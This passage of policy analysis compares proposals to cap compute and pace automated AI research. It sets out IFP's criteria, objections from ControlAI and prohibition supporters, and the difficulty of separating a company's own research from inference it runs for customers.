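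One of IFP's five conditions for any policy is that it should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. By that standard, Aguirre's cap on one linked system does well, a low cap on each task does badly, and a limit on all chips does worst. IFP criticises proposals to ban data centres for this reason, arguing that a ban would slow AI research and prevent people from using the same computing to solve other problems. ControlAI also criticises such proposals, but on grounds of national power.

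This is the most attractive of the proposals for ordinary users, since a company could use the chips withdrawn from its own research to serve customers, which could shorten the queues and lower the prices that a capacity cap would worsen. But it needs a reliable way to distinguish a company's research from its service to customers, and both consist largely of inference on the same chips. Customers could also use the extra inference for their own AI research. A threshold that covered only research inside the leading companies would miss this, and one that covered research anywhere would require the monitoring of users that IFP's approach otherwise avoids.

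Supporters of a prohibition would also object that the plan doesn't aim to stop progress. IFP says AI could still improve much faster under pacing than it does today. It would leave it to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, to set the thresholds. IFP doesn't claim that automated research is dangerous enough yet to justify applying them.
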